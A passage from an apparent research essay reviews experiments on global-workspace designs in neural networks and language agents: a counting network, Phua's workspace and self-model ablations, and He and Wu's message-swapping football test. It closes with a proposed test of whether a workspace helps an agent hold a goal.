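The researchers then left some numbers out of training and compared the network with two standard designs, an LSTM and a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models). The workspace network did significantly better on the omitted numbers in all but one condition. It took more steps to add larger numbers, as expected of a system that counts, while the other two seemed to have memorised answers.

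This is good evidence that a network arranged in this way can learn a procedure and extend it. But the comparison used the version with the hand-designed increment module, which could already add one, while the other networks had to learn addition from examples. Part of the workspace network's advantage may come from that module. The router also received the number of increments at every step, so the network never had to remember its instruction, and the router kept count in its own memory. As in Baars's account, the intermediate results were inside the workspace and the process that directed them was outside it.

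### Removing the workspace and the self-model separately

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Yin Jun Phua trained agents to remember two cues in a small simulated room and report them at different times, within 32 steps. With all four slots of its workspace, the agent reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes. With two slots it did so in 28.1%, and with none it always failed.

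The complete failure was inevitable, because the cues could reach the rest of the agent only through the workspace. The drop to 28.1% is more informative, but Phua disabled the slots after training. The part of the agent that chose actions had learned to read all four slots, so disabling some may have disrupted its choices as well as leaving less room for the cues. Distractions also pushed a cue out of the workspace, which suggests that a limited workspace can lose a goal as well as hold one. With four slots, the cue was still there after four distracting items, but with two slots it was gone by the second item.

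Another version of the agent had a self-model, a module that observed the workspace and the agent's intended action and supplied the information for a confidence rating. Removing the self-model lowered accuracy only slightly, from 88.5% to 88.2%. But the agent's confidence, which had been higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 92% of the time, was now higher only 50% of the time, the same as chance. Phua had designed the confidence rating to depend on the self-model, so this result also followed from the design. Still, the agent without its self-model is a concrete example of global availability without self-monitoring.

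Most surprisingly, random noise in the workspace only 4% as strong as the normal signal cut the basic workspace agent's accuracy from 100% to 75%, because the workspace broadcast the noise along with everything else. The agent trained with a self-model stayed above 80% even when the noise was half as strong as the signal. It remained robust when its actions bypassed the self-model, so the cause of its robustness is unclear. A workspace could evidently make error compounding worse by sending a mistake to every module before anything has checked it.

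### Where is the football?

He and Wu designed their message-swapping test to find out what modules do with the messages they receive, which none of these experiments establishes. Their main system is a language model with 6.9 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of Qwen3-8B. Each input states who holds each of four objects and where each of four people is. One module can read only who holds what, and another can read only where people are. Two more are given none of these facts and only compete for the workspace.

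The modules go through four rounds for each word of the answer. In each round, every module produces a message, the messages compete, and a weighted mixture of them goes to all four modules. When the question is where the football is, the location module has to produce the answer, but it has no information about who has the ball.

In the football example from the first section, the swapped message comes from an input in which Bill, not Jeff, has the ball. If the answer is "room", the location module ignored the message. If it is "kitchen", the module relayed a finished answer. If it is "hospital", the module took Bill's name from the message and looked him up in its own records.

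Four trained models correctly answered 98% of the questions that needed both kinds of fact. Switching off the workspace lowered their accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one kind. With the swapped message, the models gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap.

The message works by changing what the location module looks up. When He and Wu left the swapped message in place but restored the original query that the module sends to its memory, the original answer came back in all but one of the 2,048 cases. When they inserted only the changed query, without the swapped message, they got the same answer as with the full swap, again in all but one case. The most direct demonstration of broadcasting in any of these systems comes from another version, in which three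 modules held people's locations, colours and access rights. A single swapped message made all three give the right combined answers at once in 84% of cases, up from 3%.

But a workspace can also go nearly unused. In one design, a single module could read all the facts. When everything the modules received from the workspace was blocked, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct, and swapping the messages changed no answers. Another model learned to relay finished answers because He and Wu scrambled its location module's records at random during training.

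Language agents built around a shared text might well resemble the single-reader design, because their "modules" are often the same language model with different prompts, and any call that sees all the facts can work out the answer alone. A diagram of such an agent would include a workspace even if the agent made no use of it, so a score based on the diagram would also indicate a workspace.

A model doesn't need a built-in workspace to combine facts this way, either. He and Wu ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model that had to write a name and later look it up in a table of codes. Swapping the model's internal representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

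### From a few operations to hundreds of steps

Results from the small networks support the fourth prediction for short chains. A workspace can let separate modules solve a problem that none of them could solve alone, and removing the workspace can make them fail. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because in the clearest cases the researchers had blocked every other path the information could take, whereas an agent that can reread its whole context has many other paths.

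There is almost no evidence that a workspace helps an agent hold a goal. The adding network made at most nine increments per sum. The football model sees the question throughout, and its modules and workspace reset after every word, so the workspace carries nothing from one word to the next. He and Wu list maintenance among the properties researchers have yet to test. Phua's agents held two cues for up to 32 steps, but their task never changed. In the hedge-fund simulation, the temporary phase alone lasted 32 steps, and the agent then had to return to a different goal. A simulated shop takes hundreds of steps. The agent in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* ran for ten days and reproduced a published result using a hierarchy of levels and written notes, but we can't tell from a single run whether a workspace would have helped it.

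A fair test would compare two agents with the same language model, tools and notes. In one, a hub would select a few items and broadcast them to every module. In the other, each module would consult the notes itself. Both agents would need the same number of model calls, because a design like Shang's uses at least four per cycle and the extra computation alone might improve performance. The researchers could then run the hedge-fund switch with temporary phases of 32 steps and of several hundred.

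They could also borrow the football test by replacing the hub's message about the goal, just before a trade, with one from a run that had the opposite goal. If the agent then pursued the opposite goal using its own current forecasts and holdings, the hub would be steering it. If the hub passed this test but the agent still drifted as much as the one without a hub, the fourth prediction would fail for goals, even though it holds for short chains.
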